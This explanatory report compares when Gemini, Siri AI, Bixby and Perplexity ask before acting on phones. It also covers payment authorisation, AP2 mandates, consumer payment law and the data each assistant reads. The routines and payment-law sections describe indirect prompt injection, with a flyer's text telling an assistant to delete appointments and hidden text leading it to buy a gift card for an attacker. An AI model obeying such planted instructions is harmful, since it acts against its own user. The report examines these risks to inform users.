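Gemini can also choose the wrong app. By default, it uses the app it last used to contact the same person. If that was WhatsApp, a later request to "text" that person may also go through WhatsApp unless the user names another app. On its WhatsApp page, Google suggests adding "@WhatsApp" to a request to specify that app.

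Through these connections, Gemini can't read a person's WhatsApp history or write to group chats in Messages. But with the user's permission, it can read and reply to notifications, including those from both apps. In one example in Google's guide to phone controls, the user asks for the messages from a "Project group" and then tells Gemini to reply that they should meet at one o'clock. The reply goes to everyone in the group, and again Google mentions no confirmation. The incoming messages are also untrusted content, so this feature lets Gemini read a stranger's text and send messages in the same conversation.

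Users can opt in to letting Gemini call and text while the phone is locked, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. To have Gemini read and answer notifications as well, the user must turn on two switches in the Gemini app and let Android show sensitive notifications on the lock screen. After that, somebody who picks up the phone could ask for the latest messages and answer them in the owner's name. The settings make sense for a driver or a cook with wet hands, but they let Gemini rely on permission the owner gave earlier instead of requiring proof that the owner is present.

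### Settings and alarms

Gemini changes settings through a Connected App that Google called Utilities in May and now appears to call Device assistance. The sample requests include turning on the flashlight, restarting the phone and switching it off. The user can also say "Remove all my alarms". Google describes no confirmation for any of these. Turning on the flashlight hardly needs one, but a user who loses every alarm the night before a flight may not notice until the morning.

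Pixel phones with Android 17 have a newer feature called Device Help, which lets the user describe a goal instead of naming a setting. Android Authority's *Gemini can adjust system settings on any Pixel running Android 17* (2026) describes a Google employee's demonstration in which Gemini looked for ways to make the phone comfortable at night and found several settings, including dark mode and brightness. Gemini can then offer to make several changes with a single tap.

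That tap confirms all five settings, which is less tiring than answering five questions, but the user also has to judge all five at once. When Android Authority asked two Pixel 11 phones for help with the same camera feature, it got different instructions from each, so the list is worth reading before agreeing to it.

### When an app gets a direct connection

The same errand, such as booking a ride, can come under different rules. In March, Lyft was one of the six apps that Gemini operated through the screen. By November, Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* listed Lyft among the Connected Apps, along with the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. Google says screen automation won't work on an app once it is available as a Connected App.

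A Lyft customer may therefore no longer see Gemini moving through the app, and may have no virtual phone to take over. Google says that Gemini acts in other services with the user's permission, but a user who lets Gemini use Lyft has not necessarily been asked to approve a particular ride and its price. A direct connection makes it easier to require the user's approval before each booking. Whether it is safer in practice depends on whether Google or Lyft imposes that requirement.

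### Tasks that run while the user is away

In May, Google introduced Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out longer jobs in the background. According to GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, it keeps working even if the user's phone and laptop are off. At first, only people on Google's most expensive AI subscription could use it. In July, Google extended it to American subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan (Google, *What's new for Gemini Spark*, 2026).

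*Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) reported in October that Google had replaced the Spark name in the app with a button marked "Task". On 17 November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks was free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Korea. Few people had paid for the feature, but now any adult in those countries with the Gemini app could use it.

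**What Tasks asks about.** GB News reported that, at the May launch, Google stressed that Spark would never spend money or send emails without checking first. In its own post on X, Google said only that it had designed Spark to check before "major actions". Google's August help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, says that Google designed Gemini to ask before certain actions, including sending communications, changing the user's data, making purchases and submitting web forms, but that none of this guarantees protection against every risk.

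The list is broader than the one for screen automation, partly because the agent can do more. With access to Google's office services, it can cancel meetings, forward emails and delete files. The user has to review and approve edits to a shared document before the agent makes them. Google doesn't state this requirement for private documents, although its general rule about changing data may cover them. Apple makes a similar distinction for Siri.

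When a task needs the web, Gemini can use Chrome on the user's computer or a remote browser on Google's servers. Chrome asks for permission the first time, and after that Gemini asks before each task that involves browsing. The user can then review the plan, which is worth doing because Gemini picks the websites and may give them personal information.

In the user's own browser, Gemini can access every site where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use saved passwords to sign in to other accounts. In the remote browser, the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. Google then saves the sign-in data for later sessions, so the next task on that site may go ahead without a hand-off. For example, a user who signs in to a shop to track a parcel may also give later tasks access to the account. Google lets users delete this data in the settings and suggests doing so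 after sensitive sessions.

A user can also have Gemini start a task at a set time or after some event. Google's examples include a news update every morning and a new itinerary when a flight is late. When the flight is late, Gemini notifies the user and proposes a change, so the user still decides whether to make it.

In another example, Gemini reads the past week's emails every Monday at nine, writes a summary and blocks out time for focused work in the user's calendar. If it asked about each block, it would have to wait for the user's answer before adding it. If it treats the original instruction as approval, the user has agreed to calendar entries based on emails that had not yet been sent.

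Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline. It says some tasks may require confirmation and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. For scheduled tasks, a confirmation that makes Gemini wait is much more useful than a live view, which the user may not be watching.

**Buying things and calling businesses.** The November update lets Gemini call businesses, book appointments and make purchases, starting in the United States. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) relays examples from Woodward, a vice president at Google. When a warning light came on in Woodward's minivan, Gemini called two dealerships and found an appointment that fitted Woodward's calendar. Woodward also used it to buy a charger at the best price.

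Users can set a budget for purchases, and Gemini needs a person's approval before it gives out payment or private account details. Gemini identifies itself as an AI on calls, and businesses can refuse these calls.

Gemini handles purchases differently in screen automation and in Tasks. If it uses screen automation to order a coffee through the café's app, the user should have to place the order. If it buys a charger through Tasks, the user approves the use of the payment details and Gemini can do the rest. That approval may come before Gemini reaches the final total, which could include delivery or tax, so the budget could be an important second limit. The limit would be firmer if payment software rejected any charge above the budget than if the budget were only in the model's instructions, which the model could overlook. Google's public descriptions don't make clear which method it uses.

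The approval rule also covers less than it may seem to. Gemini could book a service appointment for a minivan without triggering the rule about payment details, since the booking may not require a card number. The broader rule about communications might still apply, but Woodward had already asked for the calls. A missed appointment can still lead to a fee or a wasted morning off work.

**Approving several actions at once.** Google has another agent, Gemini Agent, which works in a web browser. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes a list of proposed tasks, with buttons to confirm or decline each one and a "Confirm all" option. This is a sensible shortcut for archiving twenty newsletters, but it would also approve an email to the wrong person if one were on the list.

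## When do the assistants on Samsung phones ask?

The assistants on Galaxy phones don't follow a single rule for when to ask first. Gemini stops at checkout, as it does on a Pixel, but Google's rules don't cover Bixby or Perplexity. Bixby changes some settings immediately and only suggests changes to others, and in Samsung's guide to texting, the user taps Send. Much less is public about what Perplexity asks on these phones.

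The owner chooses between these rules, perhaps unknowingly, by choosing which assistant to call. In Android Faithful's *How Useful Are the Galaxy S26 Ultra's AI Features?*, a reviewer found the three assistants "entirely siloed" and often didn't know which one to use. The reviewer tried to reach Gemini through Bixby, but when asked to call a ride, Bixby only opened the Uber app, leaving the reviewer to do the whole booking. When the reviewer called Gemini directly, it took a DoorDash order as far as the checkout.

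### Changing a setting or suggesting it

Samsung (2026) announced a beta of the new Bixby on 20 February, as part of One UI 8.5, and called it a "device agent". The user describes what they want from the phone, and Bixby finds the setting. The full launch followed on 31 March.

In an interview that Samsung (2026) published a week later, Jisun Park, who leads the company's language AI team, said the old Bixby sorted each request into a category and ran a scenario that Samsung had prepared for it. For the new Bixby, Park said, the team turned the phone's functions into parts that a language model can call. The model makes its own plan, which can combine several functions.

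This makes Bixby more flexible but makes confirmations harder to design. When Samsung wrote every scenario, it could decide for each one whether Bixby should ask. A model that writes its own plans can combine functions in ways nobody at Samsung has reviewed, so Samsung has to attach any rule about asking to the individual function or check the finished plan against it. Apple does something like this with the risk data in its schemas. Park doesn't describe an equivalent for Bixby.

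In one of Samsung's examples, the user's screen goes dark too soon, and Bixby immediately turns on "Keep Screen on While Viewing". In another, the user asks why the screen is always on in their pocket, and Bixby brings up Accidental Touch Protection but leaves the user to switch it on.

Whether a user states a wish or asks a question doesn't reliably predict whether Bixby will act or only answer. Park's sample user says their eyes are tired and asks how to make the screen easier to look at. Park says Bixby will recommend the Eye comfort shield and activate it "right then and there", but doesn't say whether the user has to agree first. Android Faithful's reviewer asked Bixby to dim the screen further for reading in a dark room, and Bixby listed the steps instead of taking them. When the reviewer then told it to open the right page of the settings, it opened Connections, but the switch was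 under Accessibility.

Changing most of these settings without asking does little harm, because the user sees the screen change and can change it back. Mistakes with settings that protect the owner can do more harm. Park gives the example of "Make my screen visible only to me", which turns on Privacy Display, a feature that hides the screen from people nearby. Turning it on by mistake is a nuisance, but turning it off by mistake on a train could expose a bank balance. A careful design would ask before removing a protection but not before adding one. Samsung hasn't said whether Bixby does this.

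Through SmartThings, Samsung's system for connected appliances, Bixby can also start a robot vacuum or switch on the air conditioner while the user is away from home. Park mentions no confirmation for either. Because the user can't see the result, a misheard command could run for hours before anyone noticed.

### Texts and calls

Samsung is clearer than Google about text messages. In Samsung's *Send text messages with Bixby Voice on your Galaxy phone*, the user says "Text Mom happy birthday", and Bixby writes the message but does not send it until the user reviews it and taps Send. If two contacts have the same name, Bixby first asks which one to text.

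The tap gives the user a fair chance to catch a mistake, because the recipient and the text are already on the screen. It is less convenient for a driver than Siri's spoken version of the same check, which needs no hands. Elsewhere, Samsung lists sending messages among the things Bixby can do "hands-free", which doesn't fit a procedure that ends with a tap.

The texting guide was online by October 2025, months before Samsung rebuilt Bixby around a language model. It is still the best description of how Bixby handles texts, but the new version may handle them differently.

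### On a locked Galaxy

Samsung has long let Bixby do a few things on a locked phone. In an older manual, Samsung describes a "Use while phone locked" setting, which allows actions such as making a call or opening a map. The default is stricter for personal information. According to Samsung's Bixby guide, Bixby shows those results only after the user unlocks the phone, unless the user has chosen to show them on the lock screen.

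Two owners have complained about how this works, for opposite reasons. On Samsung's American forum, StalloneCapone (2026) wrote in March that Bixby on a Galaxy S26 Ultra with One UI 8.5 would not make a call until the phone was unlocked, even though the owner had turned on both the general setting for locked use and the one for calls and messages. Nobody replied, so this could be a fault on one phone or a stricter rule that Samsung introduced without changing the menus.

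The other complaint is about too little protection. In *Bixby*, a post on another Samsung forum, _S24FEuser_ (2025) reported that anyone could turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on a locked phone by asking Bixby, although doing it by hand required the password. A thief might want to do this because a phone without a connection is harder for its owner to find. The post, from September 2025, concerns the older Bixby.

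These are single reports, and neither shows how the current software behaves on most phones. The Wi-Fi case shows that a voice assistant can bypass a protection enforced elsewhere on the phone. If the lock screen requires a password to switch Wi-Fi on or off by touch, the assistant should require one too. Apple's schemas enforce a minimum authentication requirement for each action. Owners can check a Galaxy by locking it and asking Bixby to turn off the Wi-Fi.

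### Confirmation views in older Bixby services

Before the rebuild, other companies could add services to Bixby by writing capsules, small packages that Samsung listed on its Bixby Marketplace. A developer could declare that an action was part of a transaction, such as an order, and supply a confirmation view, a screen where the user approves or cancels the action. As with Apple's older system, the developer's description of the action determined what the user saw before the action ran.

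It is unclear whether this system still applies, so confirmation views are better evidence of how Bixby used to handle orders than of how it handles them today. Samsung's *Bixby support*, an undated page for developers, still describes capsules. In its example, a ready-made capsule runs an automated sequence of steps when the user says the unique name the developer gave it. But Park's account of the new Bixby mentions only functions that the language model calls, not capsules. If the model can still call a capsule, the old confirmation view may appear before an order. If Samsung has moved the service to the new design, something else would have to trigger the question.

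### What Perplexity may change

Perplexity supplies Bixby's web search on a Galaxy S26, so a user who asks Bixby for hotels with a children's pool sees Perplexity's results in Bixby's window. Bixby asks for permission to use the phone's location the first time an answer depends on it. Perplexity is also a separate assistant, but Android Faithful's reviewer found that it wasn't on every phone and had to be installed from Samsung's app store. The spoken phrase for opening it was also gone, and the reviewer believed a patent dispute was the reason.

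At the launch, Android Authority reported that Perplexity's software could read from and write to Samsung's Notes, Calendar, Gallery, Clock and Reminders. Writing calls for confirmation because an assistant that can change a calendar may move an appointment or send the user to the wrong address, as well as reveal the appointment as a read-only assistant might.

Android Authority doesn't describe any approval step for these changes. Hands-on reports don't show whether one exists, because Android Faithful's reviewer never got to use Perplexity before the phrase vanished, and the most detailed later test involved a news summary. So an owner can't assume that Perplexity will ask. A low-risk way to find out is to tell it to change an unimportant note.

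### A routine that instructs an assistant

The Modes and Routines app on Samsung phones carries out actions when something happens, such as the owner arriving at work. In the One UI 9.5 beta, a routine can also send a request to Gemini or Perplexity. Siddiqui tried this on a Galaxy S26 Ultra in November and traced how the app delivers the request to each.

For Perplexity, the routine opens a floating window, fills in the prompt and tells the assistant to send it. In the test, Perplexity searched the web and read its answer aloud without anyone touching the phone.

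For Gemini, the routine first tries to send the prompt through a service in the Google app. On the test phone, the Google app rejected the request, apparently because it accepts them only from Google's own apps. The routine then shared the text with Gemini instead, which opened with the prompt typed in and waited for a tap on Send.

This difference stops one of Samsung's own presets from working as intended. "Morning news briefing" should read out the headlines when the owner dismisses the alarm, but Samsung set it to use Gemini. Unless the owner has switched the routine to Perplexity, they get an unsent question instead.

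This tap results from a restriction on which apps may use a service, and Google doesn't seem to have designed it as a safety check. Siddiqui points out that Google could add Samsung's app to the approved ones before the final release. The user approves a prompt before the model has selected an action, so the tap doesn't confirm the action itself.

Even so, the tap can be useful, depending on where the words in the prompt come from. The news preset sends the same sentence every morning, so once its owner has read it, tapping Send every day adds no protection. Automatic sending helps here, especially for someone who is cooking or can't see the screen well.

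But a prompt can also include text from earlier steps in the routine, up to 8,000 characters in all, and one of the new steps extracts text from an image. Suppose a user builds a routine that extracts the text from a photographed flyer and asks an assistant to explain it. The prompt then includes words written by the flyer's author. If the flyer contains an instruction to delete tomorrow's appointments, the routine places it next to the user's own request, where a model would normally receive genuine instructions.

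With Gemini, the user could notice the line before tapping Send, though 8,000 characters is roughly 1,300 words, and few people would read that many on a phone. With Perplexity, the prompt is sent immediately. Siddiqui didn't test hostile text, so it isn't known whether Perplexity would obey such a line, or whether it can change the calendar from the floating window.

The routine's design partly limits the damage, because the routine ends as soon as the assistant opens and can't pass Perplexity's answer to a later step. Any harm would have to come from what the assistant can do by itself.

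Routines can also send commands to Bixby through a separate action called "Ask Bixby". Samsung's *Why is Bixby Quick Commands not working* recommends this action as a replacement for Quick Commands, an older feature that ran several Bixby commands from one phrase. The owner of a Galaxy S25 or later model can put several commands into one routine and start it by voice.

Many of these jobs don't need an assistant. A routine with a built-in step for turning on Wi-Fi does the same thing every time. If the routine asks Bixby to do it instead, a language model may interpret the request, and it can choose the wrong setting, as it did for Android Faithful's reviewer. When a routine runs with nobody watching, the built-in step is safer wherever Samsung offers one.

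### Leaked plans for Bixby

Samsung appears to be working on assistants that act on a schedule, but everything known about them comes from unreleased software and may change. Rao relays a test in which the user asked an unreleased version of Bixby to give the dollar-rupee exchange rate every morning and confirmed the task once, when setting it up. The app had an activity log and let the user pause or delete the task.

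A single confirmation is enough for an exchange rate, but Sharma and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung's 'Galaxy Claw' is no longer a mystery*, found other leaked code describing an agent that could send messages, manage email and make calls, along with hourly and daily schedules. The published lines include a general request for consent to connect the agent to apps, but no confirmation prompt before an individual message. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung One UI 9.5 leak reveals Bixby 5.0 overhaul*, describe a memory that saves what the user tells Bixby to remember and can also learn from chats if the user turns that on. If text from a stranger could reach that memory, it might influence Bixby long after the conversation ended.

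### What Samsung leaves out

Samsung's *Galaxy S26 AI experience*, a guide for owners, says Bixby offers "instant device control" and explains how to open it by voice or with the side button. The guide doesn't list which settings Bixby will change without asking or which it won't change at all.

Samsung's guides to the new Bixby don't explain how the assistant asks for confirmation or list the cases in which it does. Apple and Google leave gaps too, but both outline when their assistants should ask. Google isn't much better on phone settings, since its guide to them doesn't mention confirmations either.

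Owners can test whether Bixby asks before it changes a setting, but only where a mistake would do little harm. Testing whether it asks before resetting the phone is too risky. Samsung could add a table to its guide showing, for each group of settings, whether Bixby acts at once, asks first or requires the phone to be unlocked.

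## Who authorises a purchase, and who bears the cost of a wrong one?

A bank or payment service outside the assistant has to approve the assistant's purchase, and it can first require proof that the owner is present, such as a face or fingerprint scan. A model that has misread a request or followed a stranger's instructions can't provide that proof. But many apps charge a saved card without requiring a scan, so the assistant's own pause to check with the owner may be the only safeguard left.

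### Approving a payment with Apple Pay

Suppose an iPhone user wants a phone charger and has reached the checkout in a shop's app.

1. The user taps the Apple Pay button, and a payment sheet opens. It can show the card, the amount including tax and fees, the shipping options and the contact details.
2. After correcting any mistakes, the user double-clicks the side button and uses Face ID or a passcode. Apple lets people with phones that lack Face ID use Touch ID instead.
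3. The iPhone then releases a payment token, a code that stands in for the card details. Apple encrypts it for the particular merchant.
4. The screen shows "Done" and a checkmark.

The side button is physical, so no model output can press it. The payment sheet is less useful for checking what is in the order, because Apple advises developers in its design guidance not to list every product there. A second charger may show up only as a higher total.

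Apple Pay also supports automatic payments, which the user authorises in advance. If a café's app tops up a customer's balance this way, the customer approves the arrangement once and may never see a payment sheet when buying a coffee.

### Approving a payment with Google Pay

Google Pay has a feature called agentic checkout, which requires a saved US address. The user chooses a product and sets a target price, and Google then shows a review page with the original price, the discounted price and the target. If the user taps "Buy for me with GPay", an AI agent buys the product with the user's chosen payment method. Google sends updates by email and notification.

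Google's description of these steps includes a tap but no face scan or fingerprint. The buyer may still have to give one, depending on the card, the shop and the bank. Some banks instead send a one-time passcode. *Google Wallet just fixed the most annoying part of online checkout* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported in June that online purchases would no longer need a passcode. Whether this makes a purchase less safe depends on what the bank checks instead.

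### One tap and a stored card

Apps for coffee, rides and shopping commonly store the customer's card, so tapping "Place order" charges it at once. The customer may have last proved their identity to the app months ago, when they signed in. If Gemini taps the button, the order may look to the shop as if the signed-in customer placed it.

If Gemini fails to stop at the checkout as usual and the shop uses Apple Pay or a similar service, the user gets an unexpected fingerprint request and can refuse it. If the app has a stored card, the user is charged without a chance to refuse. Siri's question before a risky action likewise matters most when the app can take money without any further check.

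Link, a payment wallet owned by Stripe, is stricter. An AI agent connected to it can request money, but the user must approve each purchase with a biometric scan and can't use a password instead. Phone owners can get similar protection in some shopping apps by deleting the stored card and paying with a method that requires a scan.

### What Google's payment protocol records

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give shops and payment companies evidence of what a user agreed to buy. It uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed records. The signature lets the recipient check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

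AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers payment for that order, and the company that supplies the card details, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network check it.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the merchant's final order. If someone changes the order from one charger to two after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the order.

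The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model. Ordinary code must also check the mandates, which makes this defence deterministic.

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase made with the user present. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final order. The trusted screen shows the order to the user, who agrees and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both mandates. The card provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token, and the merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart before taking the payment.

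If the user won't be present for the purchase, they authenticate beforehand and approve "open" mandates, which set limits instead of describing a finished order. The agent later fills a cart and signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase stays within the user's limits. If they can't tell, they can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as practical. It also forbids the agent to reuse one unless the previous attempt has failed, so that a single approval can't be used to pay for several orders.

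The limits block only purchases the user thought to exclude. For example, "a charger, for up to $50" would allow the assistant to buy two at $20 each unless the user had also limited the quantity.

The evidence also has a weakness, because AP2 lets the company behind the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's. In a dispute, the proof that the user agreed would come from the company whose assistant the user blames.

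### Which assistants use it?

Gemini began using AP2 in November 2026. In May, Android Authority had reported that AP2 purchases were still months away. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) describes these purchases as part of a set of Tasks features that starts in the United States, but notes that Google's announcement doesn't say where payments work. There is no public sign that Siri, Bixby or Perplexity's phone assistant uses AP2.

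According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Google worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to let Gemini pay with tokens on supported cards. The user can set a hard spending cap, and Google designed Gemini to ask before it clicks "Buy". Rijo adds that Gemini sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Google hasn't explained whether the user's "yes" produces a signed mandate or requires a fingerprint, so it's unclear how much of the protocol's protection a Gemini user gets.

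Gemini also has a simpler checkout, in which the user buys from certain shops inside the app with Google Pay. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that it reached Canada in early November, with lululemon and Shoppers Drug Mart among the first shops. Google also lets the user buy now and pay later for some purchases in Gemini, so a mistaken order could leave the user with a debt.

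A new page in Google Wallet called Agents lists what the user has bought through Gemini. *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that the page is available on the web and on iPhones but not yet in the Android app, so Android users in the US have to open it in a browser.

Other features were only plans when Google described them. Google said in *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介*, a Japanese post from earlier in the year, that it would bring its checkout to the UK and extend it to hotel bookings and local food delivery. In November, it said it would next build the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for carts and checkouts, into Gemini.

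### Two chargers instead of one

Suppose a user asks Gemini for one $20 charger, sets a cap of $50, and Gemini orders two.

The shop has little reason to object, since plenty of customers want two chargers. The bank sees an ordinary $40 payment below the cap. A face scan wouldn't reveal the mistake, and AP2 wouldn't help if the user had approved a final order for two, because the mandate would match the cart. The user has the best chance of catching the error if the last screen shows the quantity or the total and the user reads it.

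The shop is also the most likely to give a refund. It can cancel the order before posting it or take the second charger back, though the user may have to pay for the return. A café is less likely to refund a second coffee. The bank could reverse the payment, but the shop would answer that it had delivered what the user's account ordered.

Google holds users responsible for unexpected purchases during screen automation and doesn't promise to refund them. Woodward acknowledges that Google hasn't eliminated every mistake in Tasks and asks users to report problems with a thumbs-down. Steele reports that normal credit card protections still apply, so users have to turn to the card company for anything the shop won't refund.

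Apple and Samsung don't seem to address purchases by assistants as specifically as Google does. Apple's iPhone software licence has long placed the risk of using the software on the user and capped most damages at $250, where the law allows. Samsung's licence also disclaims most warranties. Both companies wrote these terms for software in general.

### Payment law in the United States

A company's terms can't remove a customer's legal rights against their bank. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and voids any agreement to give up the rights it grants. A customer who promptly reports a lost or stolen debit card owes at most $50 for unauthorised payments, but one who delays can owe much more. The Truth in Lending Act limits what a customer owes for unauthorised credit card payments to $50.

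The user with two chargers would struggle to use these rules. Under both laws, a payment is unauthorised only if someone else made it without authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The user asked Gemini to buy a charger and now has a second one. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, supports the same conclusion. Under its official commentary, a program that acts for someone is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

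That act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a shop's automated system, such as typing 11 instead of 1, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. But it has no matching rule for mistakes made by the customer's own software. Federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return something because they changed their mind, so whether they can return it often depends on the shop's returns policy.

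### Payment law in the European Union

The user with two chargers has more protection under European law, because the Consumer Rights Directive usually lets a customer cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The user could therefore return the second charger without proving that Gemini made a mistake. Perishable goods are an exception, so the rule wouldn't help with an extra coffee.

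The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires banks to check two independent kinds of proof for an online payment, such as possession of the phone and a fingerprint, and to tie the approval to the amount and the payee. This reduces the risk of unauthorised purchases with a stored card but doesn't remove it, because banks can skip the check for some small or low-risk payments.

If the customer never consented to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 after a loss or theft, or the full amount if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

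For now, these rules apply to few purchases by assistants. Neither Siri AI nor screen automation works on phones in the EU, and in August Google excluded the European Economic Area from the agent that became Tasks. Screen automation is available in the UK, which kept similar payment rules after leaving the EU.

### What the law leaves open

Legislators wrote these rules for people who buy things themselves or whose cards a thief has used. An assistant that goes beyond its instructions fits neither case well. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The consumer has approved the budget but not every choice the agent might make within it, such as a non-refundable airline ticket. The article describes a new open standard that would record the terms an agent accepts and block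 riskier choices until a person approves them.

A purchase caused by an indirect prompt injection should be easier to dispute than an order for the wrong quantity. If hidden text makes an assistant buy a gift card for an attacker, the user gets no benefit and never wanted to buy anything. But the bank could argue that the order came from the user's own phone, through an assistant the user had set up to shop. Whether the attacker or the user counts as making that payment is unsettled.

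An EU directive requires a shop to label its order button so that the customer explicitly accepts an obligation to pay. If the shop doesn't, the order doesn't bind the customer. The directive doesn't specify whether an assistant can accept that obligation by pressing the button for the customer.

AP2's signed records could help settle the facts of such cases, since they are meant to show what the user and each company saw. The specification doesn't cover how to resolve a dispute or how long the companies must keep the records.

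## What personal data can each assistant read?

Siri AI can search most of what people keep on an iPhone, including messages, emails, photos and calendar entries. Gemini can read the phone's notifications, the screens of apps it operates and data from the services its user has connected. Samsung's own AI features use a profile that the phone builds from the owner's apps. The three companies differ in where they process this data, how long they keep it and whether their staff may see it.

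### What Siri AI can find

Suppose a user asks Siri AI for the restaurant a friend recommended, but doesn't remember whether the friend sent a text or an email. Siri searches a semantic index, which is part of Spotlight, the iPhone's search system. A semantic index matches items by meaning as well as by exact words, so a search for "restaurant" can find a message about a ramen place near the station. Apple says the index works entirely on the phone.

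According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), the October update expanded the index to include photos attached to messages, the names of calendar event attendees, voicemails, and the user's Safari history and Reading List. Siri AI can also recall earlier conversations. For people who turned it on in September, the assistant can therefore read more now than it could when they agreed to use it.

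Siri AI can search another company's app if the developer has connected its content to Spotlight. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that testers had got Siri to read the battery charge from electric car apps. A colleague of Lovejoy's tried the same with another car and failed.

When Siri AI answers a question about the screen, it can use content that the app never added to the index. For example, a user can open a chat in a messaging app and ask Siri to pick out the address. When Siri AI launched, neither users nor developers could block this for an individual app.

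People may also use Siri more often than they realise. Klosowski (2026) notes in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that turning on Siri AI merges it with the search box, so someone who pulls down on the screen to find a contact is also using Siri.

### Suggestions from incoming messages

Apple has also tested Suggested Actions, a feature that reads a conversation in Messages and suggests actions before the user asks for anything. If a text proposes dinner on Friday, for example, it might offer to add the dinner to the calendar.

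Apple included the feature in the first test version of iOS 27, removed it after people complained that some suggestions were random, and brought it back in the test version of iOS 27.2. Lovejoy (2026) reported on 6 October, in *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution*, that a developer had found unannounced options for people who don't want the suggestions. Apple released iOS 27.2 almost three weeks later, so the final version may handle this differently.

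Apple says it works out Siri's suggestions on the phone, using data such as messages, emails, notifications and browsing history, and doesn't store them on its servers. If Suggested Actions works the same way, an incoming text can produce a suggestion without leaving the phone. But the software still reads text from strangers without the user asking it to, which someone who never talks to Siri might not expect.

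### Where Apple processes a request

When Siri AI is on, a request may stay on the phone or go to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to run larger models without keeping the user's data. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that these servers can also determine how to respond, including whether the phone could handle the request itself. The words of a request can therefore leave the phone even when the answer comes from a message stored on it. Nothing on the screen shows which requests went to the servers.

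Apple's user guide says that only data relevant to the request goes to the servers. Before sending anything, the phone checks the server's identity and software, and it doesn't use a server whose software Apple hasn't approved. The server processes the request, returns the result and removes the data.

Apple's engineers also said in *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, that each server wipes its storage whenever it restarts. Apple lets anyone download the server software and run it on a Mac to check the company's claims. Few iPhone owners could do that, the privacy researcher Florian Schaub told Scientific American, but publishing the software lets outside experts look for problems.

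Some of the servers are in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June, says the most demanding tasks run on Google Cloud machines with Nvidia chips. These include tasks in which the model uses tools, which an assistant needs in order to act inside apps. Apple says it keeps full control of the software on these machines. It requires proof from at least two independent vendors that a part is genuine if tampering with that part could leak user data.

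Apple also said in June that the Google machines would gradually get the full set of protections over the summer. Its iPhone guide still describes only servers with Apple's own chips, so an owner who relied on the guide wouldn't learn that Google's data centres are involved.

Users can see some of what leaves the phone by turning on a report in the settings. The report lists requests that the iPhone sent to Private Cloud Compute over the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, and users can export it as a file. A search that stayed on the phone wouldn't appear there, so the report can't show everything Siri has read.

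### What Apple keeps

Private Cloud Compute doesn't keep the content of requests, but Apple stores other data about Siri. This includes the type of request, whether it succeeded and, if the user allows Siri to use location, roughly where the phone was. Apple may keep these records for up to two years. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the user's Apple Account.

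Apple also stores the text of searches, such as a request to play an album or look something up on the web. Users can turn this off, although Apple still keeps searches made through Siri if the user has volunteered data to improve it. The phone may send Apple details to help interpret a request, such as contacts' names, family relationships, the names given to people in Photos and a list of installed apps.

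By default, Apple doesn't store recordings of what people say to Siri. If users opt in to its improvement programme, Apple can keep their recordings, transcripts and conversations in the Siri app. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, reviewers check some of this material, but only Apple employees may listen to the audio. Reviewers may also see related details, such as the names of the user's contacts. Apple can keep the data for two years, or longer for the small part that people have reviewed.

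The Siri app keeps a separate conversation history. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* found that a test version kept this history indefinitely by default. The reviewer worried that a detailed record of personal habits would build up in the cloud. Apple encrypts the history end to end, so only the user's own devices can read it. The greater risk is that someone who can unlock one of those devices could read a year of questions about health or money.

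Different rules apply to data sent to ChatGPT, because Apple's guarantees for Private Cloud Compute don't cover other companies' models. Siri AI sends a prompt, photo or file to ChatGPT only when the user asks for ChatGPT, and it doesn't have the Confirm Requests switch. Apple says OpenAI isn't allowed to train on requests from users who aren't signed in to a ChatGPT account, or to store those requests unless the law requires it. For signed-in users, the ChatGPT account's settings apply.

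### Excluding an app from Siri

In iOS 27.2 and later, an iPhone owner can add an app to a list called Excluded Apps. Siri then cannot use the app's content, act in the app or answer questions about it when it is on the screen. An owner who excludes Messages, for example, can no longer have Siri read out a text or reply to one.

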